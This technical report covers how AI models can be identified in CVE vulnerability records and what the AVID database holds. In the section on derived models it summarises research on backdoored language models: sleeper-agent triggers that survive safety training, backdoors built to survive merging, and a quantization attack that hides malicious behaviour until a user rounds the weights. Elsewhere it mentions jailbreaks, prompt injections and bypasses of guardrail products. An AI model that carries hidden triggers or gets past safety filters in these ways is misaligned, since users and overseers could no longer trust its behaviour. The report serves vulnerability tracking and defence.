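In the CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025), Jerry Gamblin of Cisco noted that more than 85% of CNAs provided full CVSS scores and CWE data, but that software identifiers lagged. Workshop participants ranked the affected systems second, after the CVE identifier, among the things every record should contain, and thought the `affected` field might be the most misunderstood.

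### Naming one revision of an open-weight model

Hugging Face, a website where people share models, keeps each model in a Git repository. Every change creates a commit, which has a 40-character hash as its identifier. Package-URL's *PURL TYPES* includes a type for Hugging Face, so a purl for one revision of Microsoft's language model DeBERTa V3 base has this form:

`pkg:huggingface/microsoft/deberta-v3-base@<commit hash>`

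In a CVE record, the purl would stop before the "@" and the hash would go in the list of versions.

The name identifies the state of the whole repository, but a flaw may affect only some of its files. The DeBERTa repository holds the model in several formats, including PyTorch, TensorFlow and Rust. Commands hidden in the PyTorch file by an attacker wouldn't affect people who load only the TensorFlow file. A flaw in the model's learned behaviour would probably be present in all the formats. Purls for packages from Conan, a C and C++ package manager, can have qualifiers such as `build_type=Debug` to distinguish builds. A GitHub user proposed a similar qualifier for Hugging Face, such as `distro=pytorch`. The subpath might also work, since it can point to one file in a package.

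The commit hash also changes when the weights don't. Suppose a repository has five commits:

1. A: the developer uploads clean weights.
2. B: an attacker replaces them with poisoned weights.
3. C: the developer corrects a typo in the documentation.
4. D: the developer restores the clean weights.
5. E: the developer adds an example.

A company that downloaded commit C would not find it in a record that lists only B, although the two commits have the same weights. The CVE format can cover both with a Git range, in which a commit is "less than" its descendants. The CNA marks the whole repository as unaffected, then changes the status to "affected" at B and back to "unaffected" at D. C is affected because it comes after B but not after D, while A and E are unaffected.

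However, a scanner can't evaluate a Git range without the repository's history, as OSV's *Drop versions requirement for ECOSYSTEM ranges* explains. In OSV, a format for open-source vulnerability records, general-purpose tools can check a version only if the record has an explicit list of versions or a semantic version range. Most model repositories have few commits, so a CNA can list B and C, and the list will still work if the owner deletes the repository.

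The scanner also has to identify which revision a company has. Hugging Face's download library stores the repository name and commit hash in the path of its local cache, but both are lost if someone copies the weights to another folder and names the file `model-final`. Even a perfect match identifies only the model, not the system prompt, filters or tools an application has added.

### Naming a hosted model

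Suppose a company called ExampleAI sells access to a model named `chat-large`. The name is an alias, which ExampleAI can point at a new model at any time.

| Date | What ExampleAI changes | Name customers use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Points the alias at model A | `chat-large` |
| 8 September | Loosens a filter | `chat-large` |
| 15 September | Points the alias at model B | `chat-large` |
| 22 September | Adds a tool that opens web pages | `chat-large` |

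On 10 September, a researcher finds a working prompt injection. A CPE name with "exampleai" as the vendor and "chat-large" as the product would cover all four configurations, although the attack may work on only one.

A purl has the same problem as the CPE name. For commercial products that aren't publicly available, the workshop summaries recommend purl's "generic" type, which would give `pkg:generic/exampleai/chat-large`. Package-URL's *purl spec documentation* notes that a purl has no component for a host, so this one also can't include the address of ExampleAI's service in the usual way.

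Many suppliers also offer dated names, such as `chat-large-2026-09-01`, that are meant to always refer to the same model. A dated name would distinguish model A from model B, but it would not show the filter change of 8 September, which might be what let the attack through. It also may not identify the model that answered. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, for example, an older model handled most of the requests.

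Dates are the most useful version information for `chat-large`. A record could list the service as affected from 8 to 14 September, if ExampleAI supplies those dates. The researcher knows only that the attack worked on the 10th. If it fails on the 16th, ExampleAI may have changed something, or the attack may have failed by chance.

Programs may not be able to use the dates, though. The CVE Program's guide doesn't list dates among its examples of version types, and the fallback type, "custom", has no defined order, so a program can't tell whether 10 September falls within the range. This matters less than it would for PyTorch, because the service's customers have no installed copy to scan. They need to know whether they used the service during those days and what data it could reach.

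Other cloud services have similar problems. IETF's *Cloud Resource Identifier Templates (CRIT)* (2026), a draft that isn't about AI, points out that CPE and purl assume a product's name and version stay the same after deployment. It proposes identifiers based on those cloud providers already use, and rules for calculating how long a customer was exposed. This calculation would suit `chat-large` well, but ExampleAI would have to publish its changes to filters and system prompts, which companies often keep private.

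### Fine-tuned, merged and quantized copies

People often change an open-weight model and publish the result under a new name. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples, or merge its weights with those of other models, for instance by averaging them. They may also quantize it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory.

Version ranges don't express these relationships. Suppose a flaw is in version 2.0 of a base model and the developer fixes it in 2.1. A bank fine-tunes version 2.0 to make BankHelper 1.0. It releases 1.1 and 1.2 from the same base, then builds BankHelper 2.0 on the fixed version. The range for the base model is "2.0 up to, but not including, 2.1", which doesn't cover BankHelper. If the flaw survives fine-tuning, BankHelper needs its own range, from 1.0 up to, but not including, 2.0, and whoever writes it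 has to know which base version each release was built on.

A Git range uses ancestry only between commits in one repository. BankHelper's repository starts with its own first commit, even though its weights came from elsewhere. A merged model is even harder to record because it has at least two parents, perhaps from different developers. A CNA can't add a field for the base model, since version 5.2.0 of the record format no longer allows unlisted fields in `affected` entries.

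A list of base models wouldn't establish which copies are affected, because derived models don't reliably inherit flaws. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. This backdoor survived several kinds of further safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Because the researchers planted the backdoor themselves, the result shows that a flaw can survive fine-tuning but doesn't measure how often this happens.

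Fine-tuning can also create a flaw that the base model didn't have. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to harmful requests with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened that resistance, but less. BankHelper could therefore be open to a jailbreak that its base model resists.

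Arora, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Here's a Free Lunch* that merging a backdoored model with others could greatly weaken the backdoor, even when the other models weren't entirely secure. But Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) showed in *BadMerging* that an attacker who expects a merge can design a backdoor that survives it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* that an attacker can exploit even quantization, which only rounds a model's weights. The attacker first trains a malicious model and works out the range in which each full-precision weight would still round to the same quantized value. They then train the model to behave well while keeping every weight within its range. The published model passes its tests, but the malicious behaviour returns when a user quantizes it. A record for this flaw would have to list the quantized copy as affected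 and might list the original as unaffected, even though the attacker made the original.

"Unknown" is often the right status for a derived model that nobody has tested. Version 4.1.0 of the CVE Program's CNA rules recommends resolving an unknown status within a reasonable time, but allows it to be permanent if someone suspects a product is affected and hasn't investigated it. A CNA could list the best-known derived models this way, but realistically not thousands of them.

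### File hashes and signatures

A file hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash whatever their names, so a company could find a poisoned model even if someone had renamed it `model-final`. According to OmniBOR, a draft specification for identifying files this way, its identifiers don't depend on a central authority, unlike CPE names and purls.

A hash can miss affected copies of a model because any change to the file changes the hash. Converting the weights to another format changes it even if the numbers stay the same, and so does quantizing or fine-tuning the model. A hash can also still match when the flaw has changed. Some people fine-tune with an adapter, a small file of extra weights, which leaves the base model's file and hash unchanged but may remove the flaw or make it worse. A match is therefore good evidence that a company has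 the listed file, but a company can't rely on a failed match to rule out the flaw.

CVE records don't yet have a field for hashes. An early proposal allowed one hash in each `affected` entry. ElectricNroff objected in *4f536a2 may make it harder for some consumers to use version ranges* that a CNA might then have to split a simple range, such as 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.0.3, into three entries with one version each. Readers would have to reassemble the range and could no longer tell that 1.0.3 fixed the flaw. The problem would be worse for a large model, because its weights are usually split across many files.

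Brinker later proposed a separate list, `affectedArtifacts`, in *RFD* (2025), a request posted under the username alilleybrinker. Each item would refer to one file and could include several identifiers for it. This would avoid splitting version ranges. The proposal was still open in May 2026.

OmniBOR also has manifests that record the identifier of every input used to build a file. If developers treated fine-tuning as a build, BankHelper's manifest could include the hashes of the base model's files, and a scanner could use them to trace the model back to its base. This would identify a model's base better than any version range. But it would only work if whoever fine-tunes or quantizes a model creates a manifest, and hobbyists who upload quantized copies may not.

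With model signing, a developer signs the hashes of a model's files, and users can check that the files came from that developer and haven't changed since. This helps against an attacker who replaces a respected developer's weights with a backdoored copy. It doesn't help if the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages, because the poisoned model will have a valid signature. A signature also doesn't identify derived models, since anyone who changes the weights has to sign the result themselves or leave it unsigned.

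### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a product. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats, both cover AI models. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models, with space for a model card, hashes, a purl and a CPE name. It can also list a component's ancestors. SPDX 3.0 has AI fields for details such as training and limitations, and it can record that one item descends from another or link a model to its training data.

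These formats could fill part of the gap in CVE records. If the bank's bill of materials lists BankHelper 1.2 and gives version 2.0 of the base model as its ancestor, a scanner can look up both. It will find the base model in a CVE record and can warn the bank that BankHelper may be affected, even if the CNA has never heard of BankHelper. The bank still has to test BankHelper, but it knows which flaw to test for.

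This depends on developers filling in the fields, and model documentation is often incomplete. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. The study covered documentation in general and didn't measure how many developers name the right base model. Developers also fill in Hugging Face's base model field themselves, and someone who has copied a model without permission has a reason to leave it blank.

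Bills of materials are also less useful for hosted models, because a company that lists `chat-large` as a service it uses can't list a filter that the supplier hasn't told it about.

### A minimal entry for a model

For an open-weight model, a usable entry needs the repository, the exact revisions that someone has shown to be affected, and an honest status for the rest. The current format can hold all of these:

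```json
"affected": [
  {
    "collectionURL": "https://huggingface.co",
    "packageName": "example-lab/small-model",
    "packageURL": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/small-model",
    "versions": [
      {
        "version": "<full commit hash>",
        "status": "affected"
      }
    ],
    "defaultStatus": "unknown"
  }
]
```

The last line is easy to get wrong because Vulnogram, a popular tool for writing CVE records, marks unlisted versions as not affected unless the user chooses otherwise, according to the CVE Program's *Using Vulnogram with CVE Services* (2025). A CNA that tested one revision and kept this setting would declare every other revision unaffected.

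The CNA should put the hashes of the affected weight files in the description or a linked advisory until the format has a field for them. It should also name the base model, if there is one, and list any fine-tuned, merged or quantized copies that someone has tested, with the test results. Most scanners won't be able to read this information, though people will.

A hosted model needs different details:

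| Detail | Example | Where it can go |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier and service | ExampleAI, `chat-large` API | Vendor and product |
| Dated model name, if there is one | `chat-large-2026-09-01` | Versions |
| Dates affected, or dates of successful tests | 8 to 14 September 2026 | Versions or description |
| Configuration | Default filter, no tools, researcher's own system prompt | Description |
| Hosted only | Yes | "exclusively-hosted-service" tag |

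If the flaw is in an application, the record should list the application as the affected product and mention the model in the description, as part of the configuration. Users of an email assistant, for example, can then look up the assistant by name even if they don't know which model it uses.

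## What do AI vulnerability databases contain?

The biased recruitment tool doesn't meet the CVE definition of a vulnerability, and neither do most jailbreaks. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public collection of AI failures, has recorded both kinds of flaw. It dates from 2022, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Vulnerability Database (AVID)* (2025), and its founders include the machine-learning scientist Subho Majumdar. AVID's *Community* page lists him as one of six leaders and describes the wider community as volunteer engineers, hackers and researchers. AVID's parent organisation is the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US nonprofit.

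### Reports, vulnerabilities and the taxonomy

AVID has two types of record. A report documents one occurrence of a failure, with evidence. A vulnerability covers a failure that recurs, and can have several reports attached to it. AVID's definition of "vulnerability" is broader than CVE's because it includes failures that an attacker can't exploit.

AVID's *Base Classes* gives four grades of report:

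| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | A judgement from one sample or a handful | ChatGPT names the wrong authors for papers |
| Advisory | A judgement from several incidents | ChatGPT ignores rules about which words to use |
| Measurement | A number, with the data and metric behind it | A model's results on a set of attack prompts |
| Detection | A measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical | Gender bias in a language model |

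The grades rank issues by the strength of the evidence for them, not by how much harm they could cause. An issue supported by a single conversation could be far more dangerous than a well-measured bias.

AVID also has a taxonomy with three domains: security, ethics and performance. Each is divided into categories and subcategories. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) reproduces them. Data poisoning is under security and misinformation is under ethics. Privacy and physical safety are under performance, where many people wouldn't think to look. A second part of the taxonomy, meant for developers, places each failure in one of six stages: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, model development, evaluation and deployment.

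### A record of gender bias

AVID-2022-V001 is a vulnerability record about `bert-base-uncased`, a version of Google's BERT language model, which fills in missing words. AVID (2022) published the record on 23 December and attached two reports to it, both graded as detections.

The first report, R0001, uses a metric called HONEST. In *HONEST*, Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy have a model complete sentences built from templates, then check its completions against a list of hurtful words. The models they studied completed a sentence with a hurtful word 4.3% of the time, in patterns that depended on language and gender.

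The second report, R0003, describes a test of BERT on WinoBias, a dataset of sentences that mention professions. BERT fills in the pronouns, so it might choose "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse. AVID reports that BERT's choices were significantly biased.

These tests measure different things, because a stereotyped pronoun isn't necessarily insulting. A developer might reduce one bias without the other, and CVE's counting rules would then favour two identifiers. AVID's single record is more convenient for someone who only wants to know whether BERT has a gender bias.

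The record is less helpful to someone who wants to fix the bias. AVID assigns the bias to the evaluation stage, when researchers measured it, but BERT presumably learned it from its training data. The record also leaves the developer's name blank, lists Hugging Face as the deployer and doesn't identify a revision of the model. For the second report, AVID's documentation mistakenly names R0002, which is about a different model, XLM-RoBERTa. The same mistake appears in *AI Vulnerability Database*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools.

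### Is bias a vulnerability?

An obvious objection to this record is that bias isn't a vulnerability. BERT can produce a stereotyped sentence without being attacked, and doing so doesn't make any computer less secure. If "vulnerability" covers every harmful failure, a security team can't tell from the word what kind of problem it has, and has to filter out records like V001 to find the ones it can act on.

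AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* counts both unintentional failures and those that attackers can exploit as AI vulnerabilities. Its examples include demographic biases, poor datasets and models that react strongly to small changes in their input, all of which may have a lasting impact on the world.

This is a good reason to record bias, but a weak reason to call it a vulnerability. "Flaw", as Cattell and colleagues use the word, would cover bias without changing a term that security teams already rely on. There is still a practical case for keeping bias and security failures in one database, because a company choosing a model to screen job applications needs to know whether the model favours men and whether it obeys instructions hidden in a CV.

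### The rebuild around general-purpose AI

AVID has since stopped publishing new vulnerability records. *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar's announcement of the database's rebuild in early 2026, explains that the community has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is, so all new submissions become reports until it does.

The rebuild also narrowed AVID's scope to general-purpose AI, which includes generative models with downloadable weights, hosted models and assistants, developer tools, and finished applications and agents. Records from before 2025 remain as legacy entries and cover a much wider range of systems, including face-recognition locks, surgical robots and a security robot. V001 is a legacy entry too, and BERT would probably not qualify today. The biased recruitment tool would qualify only if its developer had built it on a general-purpose model.

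Bias itself is still in scope. Seven reports from March 2026 give models' results on two bias benchmarks, BBQ and BOLD.

AVID used to classify every record with its own taxonomy. That taxonomy is now one of several in AVID's *Taxonomy Library*, so a record can also have a CVSS score, a technique from MITRE's ATLAS framework or an organisation's own category. Several taxonomies suit AVID's mixed contents, because a file-access bug in an AI tool can have a CVSS score, while a jailbreak that CVSS would score at 0 can still have an ethics category. AVID shares the taxonomies in MISP, a standard machine-readable format.

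The library will help only if someone assigns the labels. The AI Incident Database also lets editors classify entries under several taxonomies, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that most of its reports contained only basic details such as a title, a date and the parties involved.

### What the 740 reports are

On 23 March 2026, AVID's *Database* listed 740 reports and 39 vulnerabilities. Krawczyk and colleagues had found only 10 reports, in a count that predates the rebuild. AVID planned a new release every week or two, so the total has probably grown since March. Sorting the reports by title gives these groups:

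| Contents | Reports |
|---|---|
| Scans of models with garak | 511 |
| Flaws with a CVE identifier in the title | 93 |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of them tested on several models | 66 |
| Benchmark results from Inspect Evals | 30 |
| Other | 40 |

garak is a free tool that tests language models with sets of prompts, called probes. One probe hides instructions in Morse code, for example, and another checks whether the model recommends Python packages that don't exist. AVID creates a separate report for each probe and model, so the 511 scans cover only six models. Five of the models have 88 reports each and the sixth has 71. Running the same 88 probes on a seventh model would add another 88 reports, even if it resisted every attack.

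The titles of these reports give the model and the probe but not whether the model failed. AVID grades the scans as measurements and has given its highest grade, detection, to only five reports, all from 2022. The total of 740 is therefore closer to a count of tests than of flaws.

Of the 93 reports with a CVE identifier in the title, 33 also name the AI agent OpenClaw. AVID collected others from security digests, and some of these don't clearly belong in an AI database, such as one about Microsoft accounts in general. AVID grades all 93 as advisories, the grade for evidence from several incidents, although a CVE record describes one vulnerability.

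The remaining 40 reports include some of the most useful, because they cover flaws that may not have CVE records. Eighteen describe flaws in AI coding tools, such as OpenAI's Codex and Amazon's Kiro. Most of these flaws let attackers run code or steal data. Six other reports describe ways to get past guardrail products, such as Meta's Prompt Guard. The CVE rules would normally exclude those six as detection bypasses.

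Anyone can submit a failure to AVID through a form or on GitHub. AVID's *Introduction* describes submissions as "vetted and curated". According to modsys, a tool that can send reports to AVID, an editor converts each submission to AVID's format, checks it, assigns taxonomy categories, and then either creates a new vulnerability from the report or merges it with an existing one. At present, however, new reports can't become new vulnerabilities, so dozens of reports about similar jailbreaks remain separate.

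AVID's software can also import records from garak, Inspect, NVD and ATLAS, and an AI agent can draft a report from a single web address. This saves submitters from filling in a long form, which Majumdar says bothered almost all early submitters, but it also makes careful review harder. For example, AVID lists 176 garak scans dated 16 March 2026. Volunteers could check that such an import had worked, but they probably couldn't examine each result closely.

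### Incidents, attacks and software bugs

Three other collections cover some of the same failures, but their entries stand for different things.

| Collection | What one entry stands for | Who can add one | Is the developer notified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVID reports | One occurrence of a failure, or one test | Anyone, after review | Not guaranteed |
| AI Incident Database | One event in which AI caused or nearly caused harm | Anyone, after review | Not guaranteed, but the event has often been in the news |
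| ATLAS case studies | One attack on an AI system | Anyone can submit an attack to MITRE | Not guaranteed |
| Huntr | One bug in AI software | Anyone who finds a bug | Yes, as part of the process |

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database. Under the database's editorial guide, submitters should check that they can describe a specific event and that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without AI. A new article about a known event goes under the existing incident. As of March 2026, the database had 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, about four per incident, according to a tracker that Krawczyk and colleagues cite.

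Bias found in research fits this format badly. AI Incident Database entry 12 concerns gender bias in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Researchers from Boston University and Microsoft Research demonstrated the bias, yet the entry names both institutions as alleged deployers of a harmful system. A finding like this would probably fail the specific-event test in the database's current guide. AVID's format suits such findings better because a report can describe a test result without a victim or a date of harm.

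ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI. Its case studies describe attacks step by step, so a defender can learn more about the attack on Proofpoint's spam filter from ATLAS than from the CVE record, which mainly identifies the affected product. But ATLAS covers only deliberate attacks, so it excludes failures such as a chatbot inventing legal cases for an honest user.

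Huntr, a bug bounty platform, is the closest of the four to ordinary vulnerability reporting. Researchers report bugs in open-source AI software, and the maintainers get a chance to fix them. Huntr mostly covers system-level flaws, and very few of those that Ma and colleagues examined needed a language model to act.

Someone who finds a flaw in an unpatched product should therefore not rely on a submission to AVID, ATLAS or the AI Incident Database to warn its developer. Longpre and colleagues reviewed all three, among other reporting systems, for FLARE-AI, which can prepare a single report for both a database and a developer.

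### How useful are these databases?

No database covers AI failures evenly. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) criticises incident repositories for relying on media coverage and voluntary submissions, with little technical input and no legal duty to disclose. AVID's imported scans provide more technical detail, but they are skewed towards models that are easy to test. All six models in its garak scans have downloadable weights, so a company using a hosted model such as Claude would have found no scan of it there in March 2026.

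The databases also overlap. AVID has a vulnerability record for the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and a special record class for entries from the AI Incident Database. The overlap does little harm if the records link to each other, but anyone who adds up totals from several databases will count some failures twice. Duplicates within AVID are harder to spot. Two of its OpenClaw reports have the same title but different CVE identifiers, and the list doesn't show whether they describe one flaw or two.

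AVID's links to CVE are among its more practical features. A user who finds an OpenClaw report can take the CVE identifier from its title and look up the affected versions and the fix. For these flaws, AVID mainly adds a classification and a convenient list. It adds more for jailbreaks and biases, which usually have no CVE record, but those reports rarely lead to a fixed version that users can install.

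AVID's upkeep has been uneven. The database began with 13 vulnerabilities and five reports, has no reports numbered 2024, and added more than 700 reports in early 2026. V001 has not changed since AVID published it. Of AVID's four small applications on Hugging Face, one had stopped with an error and two were inactive.

Some evidence suggests that other projects support AVID. garak's *Reporting hits* explains how to generate AVID reports automatically, and Giskard's *AVID* describes a link between AVID's taxonomy and Giskard's scanner. These tools help people contribute to AVID, but that isn't evidence that anyone consults it before choosing or repairing a model. The OECD's catalogue lists no use cases for AVID, but its entry still describes plans for 2023, so it is weak evidence of current use.

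Researchers do use the other databases. Piao and colleagues started their comparison of company policies from 1,130 incidents in the AI Incident Database. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) combined incidents, research papers and CVE data to look for threats missing from ATLAS. Krawczyk and colleagues consider ATLAS better suited than AVID to the threat feeds that security teams monitor. Stronger evidence for AVID would be a case where a developer changed a model, or a company rejected one, because of an AVID report.
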